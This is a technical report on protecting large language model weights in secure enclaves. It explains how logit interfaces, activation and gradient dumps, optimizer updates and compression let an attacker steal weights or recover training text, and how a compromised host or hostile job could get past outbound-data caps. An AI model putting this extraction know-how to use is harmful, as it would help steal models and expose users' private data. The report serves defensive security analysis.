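The outputs Y alone can still reveal the model's width, because the final matrix has far more outputs than inputs. Suppose a model has activations of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. Every set of three logits is then a weighted sum of the same two vectors, so all possible outputs lie on a plane. An attacker who collects several outputs can see that they share a plane and conclude that the model's width is two.

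Carlini, Paleka and colleagues applied this to full-sized models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They collected more logit vectors than the model's width, then used singular value decomposition to count the independent directions among them. The count was within one or two of the true width for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768. The attack found 757 because the model's activations used only about that many directions.

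Commercial interfaces didn't return full logit vectors. At the time, OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Suppose a user adds 20 to the logit of an unlikely token A, and the interface then reports log probabilities of −0.5 for A and −3 for B, the token that is normally most likely. A's biased logit is 2.5 higher than B's, so its original logit was 17.5 lower than B's. A user could measure four tokens per query this way and recover the complete vector by repeating the process across the vocabulary.

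OpenAI gave permission for the attack and confirmed the widths.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

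The recovered matrices for ada and babbage had typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007, after allowing for an unknown change of coordinates. Without the activations, an attacker can't determine which coordinates W uses for them, which leaves an unknown h × h matrix for a model of width h. Normalisation gives every activation the same length, which in principle narrows the ambiguity to a rotation or reflection. An activation dump that includes the layer's inputs removes the ambiguity completely.

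In Khilar's toy model, the attack still found the correct width when the noise was about as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. An enclave operator who rounds logits might therefore protect the final matrix but still reveal the model's width.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Their paper had suggested several such changes, including adding noise and stopping users from combining logit bias with log probabilities. That combination had made the attack ten times cheaper.

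The final matrix of the 70B model contains about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers because of the nonlinear functions in between. A research job that returns full logits would expose the matrix without any of the queries used to reconstruct logits. 8,192 logit vectors take up about 2.1 GB, the same as the matrix.

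### Extraction from queries alone in 2026

Recent query-only attacks can recover complete networks, but only small ones. Most target networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. As the input changes, each neuron switches on or off at a definite point, which puts a sharp bend in the network's output. An attacker who finds many bends from the same neuron can work out the direction of its weights. The attacker recovers one layer at a time, using the recovered layers to study the next.

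Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, extracted neural networks even though the attacker saw only the predicted category. The networks classified small images of digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. On random inputs, the copies agreed with the originals at least 98.4% of the time.

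The smaller networks have about 13,500 parameters, which fit in 54 kB at four bytes each. Extracting one took about 5.3 billion queries, and the networks with six hidden layers took about 106 billion. Each query returns one of ten labels, which carries at most 3.3 bits, so the labels for the smaller network could hold about 2.2 GB, roughly 40,000 times the size of the recovered parameters. The information bound gives only the minimum number of queries, and an attack through a narrow interface can need far more.

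Hiding a network's architecture may not provide much protection either. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, extracted ReLU networks from their raw numerical outputs without knowing the number or width of their layers. The attacker guesses a layer's width and increases it in steps of one. If the guess is too large, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in zeros, and the number of zeros shows how far off the guess was.

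None of these attacks has recovered a complete language model. The obstacles are that language models accept tokens instead of arbitrary numbers, contain attention and normalisation, and mostly use functions without sharp bends. Activation dumps remove most of these obstacles because they record the numbers entering and leaving each part of the model.

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, October 2026) gave its attack that kind of internal access to small classifiers with four hidden layers. The program used hidden activations to group measurements by neuron, and gradients to locate the boundaries between categories. It also read the true weights at several stages, partly to supply the earlier layers while it worked on the next one.

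They compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

| Hidden neurons | Directions accepted, ReLU | Directions accepted, Leaky ReLU | Agreement with the original, ReLU / Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20 | 25 | 99.3% / 100% |
| 56 | 29 | 35 | 100% / 100% |
| 256 | 139 | 226 | 100% / 100% |
| 832 | 499 | 807 | 56.4% / 58.3% |

The first three networks classified artificial data, which was easy enough that copies with many missing neurons could still agree perfectly with the originals. The largest network classified photographs, and for its Leaky ReLU version, the program found 97% of the neuron directions, but the copy disagreed with the original on more than 40% of images. A direction doesn't include the neuron's sign, and the program got only 54% of the signs right, little better than chance.

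The rank condition may partly explain the better results with Leaky ReLU. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every recorded input, the measurements contain no information about the weights that multiply its output. However, the program also accepted Leaky ReLU directions by comparing them with the true weights, so the activation function alone may not explain the difference.

These results probably understate what a thief could do with a full activation dump. Biswas and colleagues used activations mainly to sort measurements. With enough varied inputs to each matrix and the matching outputs, they could have solved for the weights directly, including their signs.

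### Training an imitation on dumped activations

A thief may want a model that behaves like the original more than an exact copy of its weights. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish four goals:

| Goal | What the copy must do |
|---|---|
| Exact extraction | Have the same architecture and weights |
| Functional equivalence | Give the same output for every possible input |
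| Fidelity | Agree with the original on a chosen set of inputs, including its mistakes |
| Task accuracy | Perform the original's task well |

The inputs and outputs of a whole network can't identify its exact weights. For example, swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. This ambiguity disappears when a dump contains both the inputs and outputs of a single matrix, because the position of every value is fixed.

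The thief makes an imitation by training another model to reproduce the original's outputs. If the thief has only text, each token provides at most 17 bits, enough to identify one of about 128,000 possible tokens. An activation between two blocks of the 70B model provides 8,192 numbers, or 131,072 bits.

If a dump contains the values entering and leaving every block, the thief can also train each imitation block separately, using those values as its inputs and targets. Each block has about 850 million weights to learn, compared with 70 billion for the whole model. Jagielski and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for some deep random networks, common learning methods need a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth. Training each block separately should avoid much of that difficulty, because no block is very deep.

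A dump of the activations for 500,000 tokens at all 81 points before, between and after the blocks would take up 664 GB, nearly five times the size of the model. Nobody appears to have measured how well someone could imitate a large model from such a dump, or how many tokens they would need.

The information bound gives less protection against imitation than against copying. A capable open model already contains most of the necessary knowledge, so a thief who starts with one may need only a small part of what makes the protected model better. Even if the outbound limit is low enough that copying 140 GB would take years, a thief might still get enough activations in a month to improve another model.

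*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested ten defences and six ways of imitating a language model from its text answers. More queries didn't always produce a better imitation, and a defence that worked against one attack could fail against another. These results may not apply to activations, which contain much more detail than text.

### Means, norms and histograms

How much a summary statistic reveals about the weights depends on whether a thief can still match inputs with outputs.

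| Output for the up-projection over 500,000 tokens | Size | What an honest dump reveals about W |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs and outputs | 36.9 GB | The whole matrix, if the inputs are varied enough |
| Mean input and mean output | 74 kB | One equation for each output |
| Norm of each token's output | 1 MB | Combinations of the entries of WWᵀ, if the thief knows the inputs |
| 64-bin histogram of the outputs | 256 bytes | The overall range of the outputs, but no equations for individual weights |

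Saving only mean activations may not protect the weights. Because the layer is linear, the mean output equals the mean input multiplied by W, so a pair of means is as useful to a thief as the input and output for one token. One pair averaged over all 500,000 tokens is harmless. But if a researcher saves a separate pair for each of 8,192 varied prompts, the file holds 604 MB of data, the same as the smallest raw dump, and could determine the whole matrix.

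For an input x, the squared norm of the output is x(WWᵀ)xᵀ, and WWᵀ has 33.6 million distinct entries. To determine WWᵀ, a thief would need the output norms and inputs for at least that many tokens, and the inputs take up about 550 GB. The thief would then have WWᵀ but not W.

A histogram is safer still because it doesn't show which token or position each value came from. A researcher could use one to see that a few activations are approaching float16's limit. A hostile author could still build a histogram from chosen weights, but a 256-byte output can leak at most 256 bytes of them.

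If a bug requires raw values, a small dump may be enough. The up-projection's inputs and outputs for 100 tokens take 7.4 MB and show what the matrix does in at most 100 of 8,192 directions, about 1.2%. An operator could ask researchers to use the same 100 tokens whenever possible. As long as the weights stay the same and the graph doesn't alter the activations before they reach the matrix, repeating the dump gives a thief no new information about the matrix.

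## Gradient dumps: what a backward pass reveals about weights

An activation dump comes from a model's forward pass. A researcher debugging a training job usually needs the backward pass as well, which starts from the loss and works back through the layers to calculate gradients. The backward pass multiplies by the same weight matrices as the forward pass, so a gradient dump can also reveal them. Researchers use "gradient" for four different things, which differ greatly in how much they reveal about the weights.

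### Four gradients of one layer

In a linear layer y = xW, the error signal δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to y, with one entry for each output.

| Gradient | Formula for the layer | What it reveals about W |
|---|---|---|
| With respect to the model's input | w, if the layer is the whole model and has one output | All the weights at once |
| With respect to activations | δ on the output side, δWᵀ on the input side | All of W, given enough independent pairs |
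| With respect to the weights | xᵀδ, summed over tokens | Nothing directly |
| Optimizer update | −η xᵀδ for plain gradient descent with step size η | The current weights, if the thief knows the starting weights |

The two-by-two layer from the previous section had the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3) in its weight matrix, and turned the input (1, 2) into (0, 7). Suppose the output should have been (−3, 8), and the loss is half the squared distance between the two. The error signal is then (0, 7) − (−3, 8) = (3, −1), and the four gradients are:

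- **Input.** Treat the first output as the whole model, f = 2x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is (2, −1) for every input, and those are its weights.
- **Activations.** The gradient on the input side is δWᵀ = (3×2 − 1×1, 3×(−1) − 1×3) = (5, −6).
- **Weights.** Multiplying each input by each error gives a matrix with the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2).
- **Update.** With η = 0.1, the update has the rows (−0.3, 0.1) and (−0.6, 0.2). Adding it to W gives the new weights, (1.7, 1.1) and (−1.6, 3.2).

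An honest job can return weights as an input gradient. Suppose a researcher wants to know which change to the values entering the 70B model's final matrix would favour the token "true" over "false". They can compute the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to those values. Because the final matrix is linear, that gradient is exactly the "true" weights minus the "false" weights, 8,192 numbers in a 16 kB file. A hostile author could request the gradient of one up-projection output with respect to the up-projection's input and receive 8,192 weights.

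### Milli and colleagues' attack on two-layer networks

Companies sometimes explain a model's decision with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the input affected the answer. The simplest saliency map is the input gradient. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues studied how quickly such explanations reveal a secret model.

Their attacker can choose any input x, and receives both the output f(x) and the gradient ∇f(x). The secret model is a two-layer ReLU network with d inputs and h hidden neurons:

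f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0),

where Aᵢ holds the weights entering neuron i, and wᵢ is the weight on its output. While no neuron switches on or off, the network is linear and its gradient stays constant. When neuron i switches, the gradient changes by exactly wᵢAᵢ. The attack looks for these changes:

1. Choose a random straight line through the space of inputs.
2. Find two points on the line with different gradients. Keep halving the distance between them until, almost certainly, only one neuron switches in the gap.
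3. Subtract one gradient from the other to get that neuron's wᵢAᵢ, up to its sign.
4. Repeat this for every neuron. Then use ordinary outputs at 2h points to work out the signs.

For example, suppose two neurons have the weights (2, −1) and (1, 3), and both have an output weight of 1. At the input (1, 0), both are on, so the gradient is the sum of their weights, (3, 2). At (−1, 1), only the second is on, so the gradient is (1, 3). Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives the first neuron's weights, (2, −1).

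Milli and colleagues proved that the attack needs O(h log(h/p)) queries to find, with probability 1 − p, a network that computes the same function. The number of queries therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of neurons, h. No method could do much better, because the network has dh + h parameters, where d is the number of inputs, and each query returns only d + 1 numbers. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of dh queries, so gradients reduce the number of queries by a factor of about d. The proof assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more neurons than inputs.

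Using gradients reduces the number of queries an attacker needs but hardly reduces the amount of data, since each gradient contains d numbers. A limit on outbound bytes would therefore restrict attacks with and without gradients about equally, while a limit on the number of jobs would be far weaker against the gradient attack.

The experiments used a simpler method that works on any architecture, in which an attacker trains a copy to match the secret model's outputs and gradients. They compared this copy with one trained on outputs alone. The secret models classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small photographs (CIFAR10).

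| Secret model | Reduction in queries from using gradients |
|---|---|
| One layer, digits | About 1,000 times; a single query was enough |
| Two layers, digits | About 100 times |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10 queries instead of 1,000 to reach 95% accuracy |
| Convolutional network, photographs | 100 queries instead of 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, photographs | About 10 times, to reach 75% accuracy |

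SmoothGrad blurs gradients by averaging them over several noisy versions of an input, but the copies learned practically as well from these averages as from raw gradients. The attacker didn't need realistic inputs to copy the digit model. With random noise as input, ten gradient queries produced a convolutional copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one with only 71%. Choosing the wrong architecture for the copy could be a bigger obstacle, as gradients hardly helped when a ResNet-18 copy had to imitate a VGG11 model.

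The advantage was smallest for the largest networks, so these results don't show how much gradients would help against a model with billions of weights.

### Has anyone extended the attack to transformers?

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies that use model explanations in an attack. Thirteen extract models, and none of those lists a transformer, the architecture behind language models, as its target. Most targets are image classifiers or models of tabular data. One of the larger attacks, MEGEX, used gradients to reach 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for a similar attack without gradients.

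Milli and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the 70B model's feed-forward layers. Each layer has 28,672 hidden neurons but only 8,192 inputs, so the neurons' weight vectors can't all be linearly independent. The gated design also lacks the points the proof's method searches for, where a neuron switches abruptly on or off.

Mathematicians have made more progress on recovering transformer weights from ordinary queries. The method in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* feeds a single attention head only two tokens at a time. The head's output then depends on an S-shaped function, which the attacker can invert to get a linear equation for the weights. Real models have many heads and add their outputs. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separates the heads by repeating one token different numbers of times. For H heads of width d, this takes 4Hd² − 2H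 + 1 queries, or about 268 million per head at a width of 8,192.

Kim and Kim also extend their method to a complete one-layer transformer with a ReLU feed-forward part, which can have more neurons than inputs under certain conditions. Their attacker can enter arbitrary numbers in place of tokens, and their proof of exact recovery assumes unrounded outputs. Nobody appears to have published a gradient-based attack that recovers a full-sized transformer. But a gradient dump from inside the model makes such an attack unnecessary, because it lets an attacker work on one matrix at a time.

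### Activation gradients on both sides of a matrix

In the small example, the error signal (3, −1) became (5, −6) after passing back through the layer. Suppose a second token's error signal, (1, 1), becomes (3, 2). If a and b are the weights in the first row of W, then 3a − b = 5 and a + b = 3, so a = 2 and b = 1. The second row follows in the same way. This is the previous section's least-squares recovery applied to the backward pass, and the rank condition now requires the thief to have as many independent error signals as the matrix has outputs.

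That changes which matrices are easiest to steal. The down-projection has 28,672 inputs but only 8,192 outputs, so the gradients from 8,192 tokens can determine it. Those gradients take up 604 MB (134 MB on the output side and 470 MB on the input side), compared with at least 2.11 GB for an activation dump. For the up-projection, activations require less data than gradients.

A gradient dump taken between blocks already contains half of what the thief needs. Each block adds its down-projection's output to the activation passing through, and the backward pass copies gradients unchanged through an addition, so the gradient at a block's output is also the error signal for its down-projection. An operator who has released gradients between blocks should be careful about later requests for gradients inside them, which could supply the other half.

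A nonlinear function between the two measuring points makes recovery harder but doesn't prevent it. According to the formula in *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026), the backward pass multiplies each error by the slope of that function and by a normalisation factor before applying the transposed weights. A thief who also has the activations can calculate the slopes.

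The choice of loss also affects how much a gradient dump reveals. If the loss scores only a prompt's last token, the error signal in the final layer's feed-forward part is zero for every earlier token. A 500-token prompt then gives one equation per weight row instead of up to 500.

In *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) tested how much an attacker who holds only one side of a split model can learn from activation gradients. In their setup, a customer's computer runs the first layers of an image classifier and a server runs the rest. The server never returns predictions, only the gradient with respect to the activations it received. When the server held five layers of a VGG-11 model, attackers without any of the original training data built a copy with about 85% accuracy, against the original's 92%. The copies were much worse when the server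 held more layers.

The attacks also worked better on weights that stayed fixed or changed slowly. In training from scratch, the same input produced very different gradients from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next, so the attacker's measurements were inconsistent with each other. Most analysis jobs in an enclave would run on fixed weights, which are easier to steal.

### Weight gradients and the data behind them

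A weight gradient is the input multiplied by the error signal, so W doesn't appear in it. For a single token, the gradient reveals both factors up to scale. In the example, the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2) are both multiples of the error signal, and the columns are multiples of the input. The input could be (1, 2) with an error signal of (3, −1), or (2, 4) with an error signal of (1.5, −0.5).

*GradMetaNet* (2025) shows that, for each weight matrix in a transformer, the products from several tokens add up. This makes the individual factors harder to separate, but a sum over 500 tokens contains at most 500 independent directions, so it still reveals the space in which the 500 inputs lie. The gradient matrix is also highly redundant. For one token, the up-projection's gradient takes up 470 MB as a matrix, while the two vectors that produce it take up only 74 kB.

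Single-token gradients for a whole model could help a thief recover weights indirectly. From each matrix's gradient, the thief can learn the direction of that matrix's input. If one matrix feeds another with no nonlinear function between them, the second matrix's input is the first one's output, so the two gradients give an input–output pair for the first matrix, with one unknown scale factor. Enough pairs would determine the first matrix, apart from its overall scale.

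The training data is at more immediate risk. In *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) reconstructed images from the gradients of small image classifiers. They studied federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of data. Many layers add a trainable constant, called a bias, to each output, and its gradient is the error signal itself. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore removes the unknown scale. In the example, the weight gradients for the first output are (3, 6) and the bias gradient is 3, so the input is exactly (1, 2).

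From there, Eltaras and colleagues worked back through the convolutional layers by solving linear equations. On one set of images, their average squared error was 0.00000022, compared with 0.09 for an older method that guesses an image and adjusts it until the gradients match. Their method took about 6 seconds on an ordinary processor, a tenth of the older method's time. They also extended it to batches of images, assuming that a single image dominates the gradient for each category.

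Researchers have reconstructed text from much larger models:

- Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, tested GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B, and still recovered meaningful text from gradients averaged over as many as 128 examples.
- Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, recovered text from Gemma 3 4B after adding noise to the gradients. Scores for matching individual words stayed above 70% at noise levels that defeated an earlier attack.

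Most of these attacks assume that the attacker has the model's weights. The older guess-and-adjust method, for example, needs the exact weights that produced the gradient (*Gradient Mirage*, 2026). A researcher outside an enclave doesn't have them, but an insider or someone who stole a checkpoint might.

Some leaks don't require the weights. Eltaras and colleagues' division is one, and another comes from the table that turns tokens into vectors. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the rows for tokens in the batch have non-zero gradients. The 70B model's table has about 128,000 rows, so one bit per row would reveal every distinct token in the batch in 16 kB.

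Withholding gradients wouldn't be enough to protect the text. With GPT-2's public weights, the attacker in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) recovered 94.2% of tokens from the activations after layer six alone. Such recovery is harmless when researchers supply their own prompts, but if a job trains on users' conversations or licensed text, an operator should treat gradient and activation dumps as copies of that text.

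### Optimizer updates

A thief who has an old copy of the weights needs only the later updates to reconstruct the current weights. The old copy could be a stolen checkpoint or an open model that the developer started from. In the small example, anyone who knows the original W can add the update and get the new weights exactly.

An update can also reveal the gradient. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) notes that after one step of plain gradient descent, dividing the update by −η recovers the gradient. This also recovers any training data the gradient contains. Updates from other optimizers reveal less. Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. On its first step, every weight moves up or down by about η, so the update reveals little more than the gradient's signs. After that step, the example's weights would be (1.9, 1.1) and (−1.1, 3.1).

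Weight decay creates a more direct leak, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a decay rate λ, the update includes the term −ηλW, a scaled-down copy of the weights. The gradient usually obscures this term. But in a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that has received no tokens for a long time has a gradient of zero, so its entire update is −ηλW. A researcher who dumps the updates to find out why the expert isn't learning would receive all of its weights. Scaling the weights down doesn't protect them, because floating-point numbers are about as precise for small values as for large ones. An operator could prevent this leak by removing the decay term before releasing updates.

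A full update is as large as the model, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method Tinker uses, makes updates much smaller. At rank 32, the LoRA matrices for all 240 feed-forward matrices take up 566 MB, compared with 113 GB for the feed-forward matrices. If a developer creates a protected model by applying LoRA to an open one, a thief needs to steal only the LoRA matrices.

Developers could make old copies of a model useless by rotating its coordinates over time, as *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes. In tests on GPT-2 models, the rotations had almost no effect on training. Repairing a Llama 3.2 1B model assembled from layers saved at different times took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train it from scratch. An update taken after a rotation shouldn't fit an older checkpoint either.

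### What a researcher needs to fix a training fault

Researchers can diagnose many training faults from three numbers per layer: the norm of the weight gradient, the share of its entries that are zero, and its largest absolute value.

Suppose a researcher sees the loss jump in a fine-tuning job. The gradient norms are about 0.5 from layer 80 down to layer 32, then about 4,000 from layer 31 down to layer 1. The backward pass runs from layer 80 to layer 1, so the fault begins in layer 31. If the largest entry there is 3,990, a single weight accounts for almost the whole norm, and the researcher can look for one malformed example or a hardware error. If the largest entry is 2, the problem affects the whole layer, and a wrong scaling factor is more likely.

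The share of zeros helps detect gradients that are too small for float16, which rounds values below about 0.00000003 to zero. Gradients are often very small, so a layer with 60% zeros may be losing most of its training signal this way. The usual fix is to multiply the loss by a number such as 1,024 before the backward pass and divide the gradients by it afterwards. If all of a layer's gradients are zero, the layer is probably disconnected from the loss, perhaps because someone froze it by mistake.

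| Output for the 70B model | Size |
|---|---|
| One statistic for each of 80 layers, at four bytes each | 320 bytes |
| All three statistics for 80 layers | 960 bytes |
| All three for each of the 560 matrices in those layers | 6.7 kB |
| Weight gradient of one up-projection | 470 MB |
| Activation gradients between all blocks, for one 500-token prompt | 664 MB |
| All weight gradients | 140 GB |

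The three statistics for 80 layers are about 146 million times smaller than the full weight gradient. A job that reports them at every step produces only 96 MB over 100,000 steps. A researcher could reduce this further by requesting them only when the norm exceeds a threshold.

These numbers don't help with every fault. For example, a wrong sign in the loss reverses every gradient but leaves all three statistics unchanged. To find this error, the researcher would need to compare the job with a trusted version inside the enclave and report only which layer differs first.

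A hostile author could misuse even these statistics by choosing the loss. If the loss is half the sum of the squared weights, its gradient is W, so statistics calculated over a single entry would reveal that weight. An operator could prevent this by allowing only losses that depend on log probabilities, like Tinker's custom losses, and by having the enclave's own software calculate the statistics over whole layers.

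## The SL5 draft standard's limit on outbound data

Most faults can be diagnosed from a few kilobytes of output, but a hostile graph author can put weights into output of any kind. The SL5 draft therefore limits how fast bytes can leave each weight enclave, which works even if nobody recognises the weights in the output. Hardware at the enclave's edge enforces the limit, and the operator sets it low enough that copying the model would take too long to be worthwhile.

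### The cap and its main assumption

The cap is a backstop for the draft's other controls, such as the rule that only tested and signed code may run in an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also want operators to process outputs inside the enclave before sending them out, for example by aggregating results or removing a model's reasoning text from its answers. Systems that need a lot of data can move into the enclave so their traffic never crosses the boundary. Transfers too large for the link must leave on encrypted physical media.

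Anthropic already limits outbound traffic, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). The SL5 draft leaves the threshold in bytes as an open question, to be settled based on the model's size and the threat.

The approach assumes that protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they aren't, the draft calls for alternative controls but doesn't name any.

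To test this assumption on debug output, suppose an operator wants stealing the 140 GB example model to take at least a year. The cap on outbound data is then about 4.4 kB per second, or 384 MB a day.

| Output | Size | Time to leave the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| One NaN flag for each of 80 layers | 10 bytes | Almost none |
| One vector of 8,192 numbers | 16 kB | 4 seconds |
| Activations at one layer, 500,000 tokens | 8.2 GB | 21 days |
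| Inputs and outputs of one up-projection, same tokens | 36.9 GB | 96 days |
| Activations before, between and after all blocks, same tokens | 664 GB | 4.7 years |

The assumption holds for flags and single vectors but not for activation dumps. Saving one layer's activations for 1,000 prompts is a fairly routine request, but it would take up the whole link for three weeks.

This problem is less severe for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the size of each activation but quadruples the size of a weight matrix. For a model with 2 trillion weights, or 4 TB, a one-year cap would be about 127 kB per second. An 8.2 GB dump would take 18 hours to send at that rate. But researchers can ask for more prompts or layers, so dumps have no inherent maximum size.

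### A budget for all jobs and users

A training job that returns 1,000 four-byte values at each of 10,000 steps sends 40 MB, so 3,500 such jobs would send as much data as the model contains. If 50 researchers each ran four of these jobs a day, they would reach that total in 17.5 days. The one-year cap would allow only nine such jobs a day across all researchers.

A limit on each job would not prevent this, because all 3,500 jobs could stay within it. A limit on each user is also weak against someone who controls several accounts or breaks into a server that receives everyone's results. The operator therefore has to add up outputs across all jobs and users.

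A hardware cap does this automatically for a single enclave, since every byte uses the same link. But the draft allows several enclaves at different sites. If two of them hold the same model, and each cap is set so that copying the weights out would take a year, a thief who can use both needs only six months. The caps also don't count data that leaves on physical media. The budget should therefore cover each model across all enclaves and physical media, and it should not reset each month while the weights are still valuable.

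Debugging output also shares the cap with the model's ordinary output. At four bytes per token, 4.4 kB per second allows about 1,100 tokens per second across the whole company. In the draft, SL5 models are expected to write and run research experiments, which could easily use more than that. If they did, an operator would have to raise the cap, and stealing the weights would then take less than a year.

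### How much compression helps a thief

A thief doesn't have to take all 140 GB, because a compressed copy may be good enough. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied how small such a copy could be. Ordinary compression methods keep a model fast to run, but a thief can accept a copy that takes a lot of computation to repair before use. Brown and colleagues replaced small groups of weights with the closest entries from a shared table, then fine-tuned the model to restore its performance.

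The table below applies their compression levels to the example model's 70 billion weights. Guessing on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, scores about 25%.

| Model tested | Bits per weight | MMLU score, original and recovered | Size of a 70B copy | Jobs of 40 MB | Days under the one-year cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 56.5, 55.5 | 17.8 GB | 445 | 46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 56.5, 54.9 | 10.1 GB | 252 | 26 |
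| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 56.5, 48.4 | 5.1 GB | 127 | 13 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 70.5, 65.5 | 26.3 GB | 659 | 69 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 70.5, 61.2 | 19.8 GB | 495 | 52 |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues call this 16 times compression, but 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. Random weights scored only 25.6 after the same fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning didn't simply teach a new model from scratch.

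The larger model lost more, even with more bits per weight. That may be partly because it was fine-tuned on only 50 million tokens, compared with 1 billion for the smaller one. A thief with a large budget could presumably fine-tune on more.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama 3 70B, the example model, might compress to 0.1 bits per weight. A copy would then take up 875 MB, which 22 jobs could carry. The evidence for this is weak because they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but didn't run a full evaluation of the compressed model. Qwen2-1.5B had also already lost 8 points at 0.58 bits per weight.

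Compression also shortens the time available to catch a thief. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which adds up to 31% over a year but 2.6% over 26 days.

In a graph-only enclave, a thief would have to compress the weights before they leave, so the hostile graph would need to contain the clustering steps, and a reviewer might ask why an analysis job clusters weights. Rounding to four bits is much easier to disguise. It would reduce the 70B model to 35 GB, which would take 91 days to send under the one-year cap.

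If the operator plans for 1.15 bits per weight, a true one-year cap is about 320 bytes per second, or 28 MB a day. The training job would take 35 hours to send its 40 MB of results. Sending the largest absolute value after each of 1,200 operations, a total of 2.4 kB, would take eight seconds.

Changing the weights offers limited protection. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3–10% harder to compress. They also found that an attacker could partly undo a defence that keeps rotating the weights' coordinates. A watermark worked better, storing 128 bits in one layer's weights, enough to record when and where that copy was in use. It survived fine-tuning without errors, but they didn't test it against deliberate removal. A watermark can help a developer recognise a stolen model and investigate the theft, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

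### Why tracking dependence on weights isn't enough

An operator might try to reserve the budget for outputs that depend on the weights and let everything else through. Software can track this dependence by labelling each weight tensor, then labelling the result of any operation that uses a labelled tensor.

But nearly every output would get the label. In the experiment that compares true and false statements, the first layer multiplies its input by weights, so all later activations and the final vector depend on them. NaN flags do too, because different weights could produce different flags. A tensor's shape wouldn't get the label, but the researcher could have calculated it outside the enclave. There is usually no reason to run a job on the weights to get an output that doesn't depend on them.

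More detailed tracking could flag outputs that come straight from a weight matrix without involving a prompt. That would catch a graph that returns a slice of weights, but would miss one that multiplies the matrix by a specially chosen input, because an ordinary layer has the same structure.

The number of possible outputs is a better measure. An output with N possible values can reveal at most log₂ N bits, no matter how the graph computes it. This rule gives the 6.3-bit limit on a job that returns only the first differing layer.

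This count has to include everything the researcher can observe. For example, if a run can last up to an hour and the enclave reports the run time to the nearest millisecond, the run time alone could carry almost 22 bits. Reporting it to the nearest minute would reduce that to about 6 bits.

### Composition attacks

A cap on outbound data slows leaks whatever their cause. The draft is also meant to prevent composition attacks, in which a compromised host machine combines permitted operations to get data out.

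Suppose an approved job loads a weight matrix, multiplies it by some activations and returns the norm of the result, which should be a single four-byte number. If the accelerator checks only whether each operation has a valid signature, a compromised host can load the matrix, skip the multiplication and the norm calculation, and return the matrix itself.

The firmware check that Thiergart and colleagues suggest would block requests to return a matrix that the host has just loaded. Alternatively, the operator can fuse the four steps into one kernel, so the host has no separate "return" operation to misuse. The operator must then verify that the kernel can't leak data, alone or in combination with other kernels.

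According to the draft, current accelerators can't prevent composition attacks, though a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC checks task sequences in firmware. Fused kernels don't require the chip maker's help but may be harder to build. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training or for research on a model's internals.

Both would make debugging harder. Adding a NaN flag changes the sequence of operations, so the operator would have to approve the new sequence. With a fused kernel, a log of kernel names would show one name for all four steps, and a crash wouldn't reveal which step had failed.

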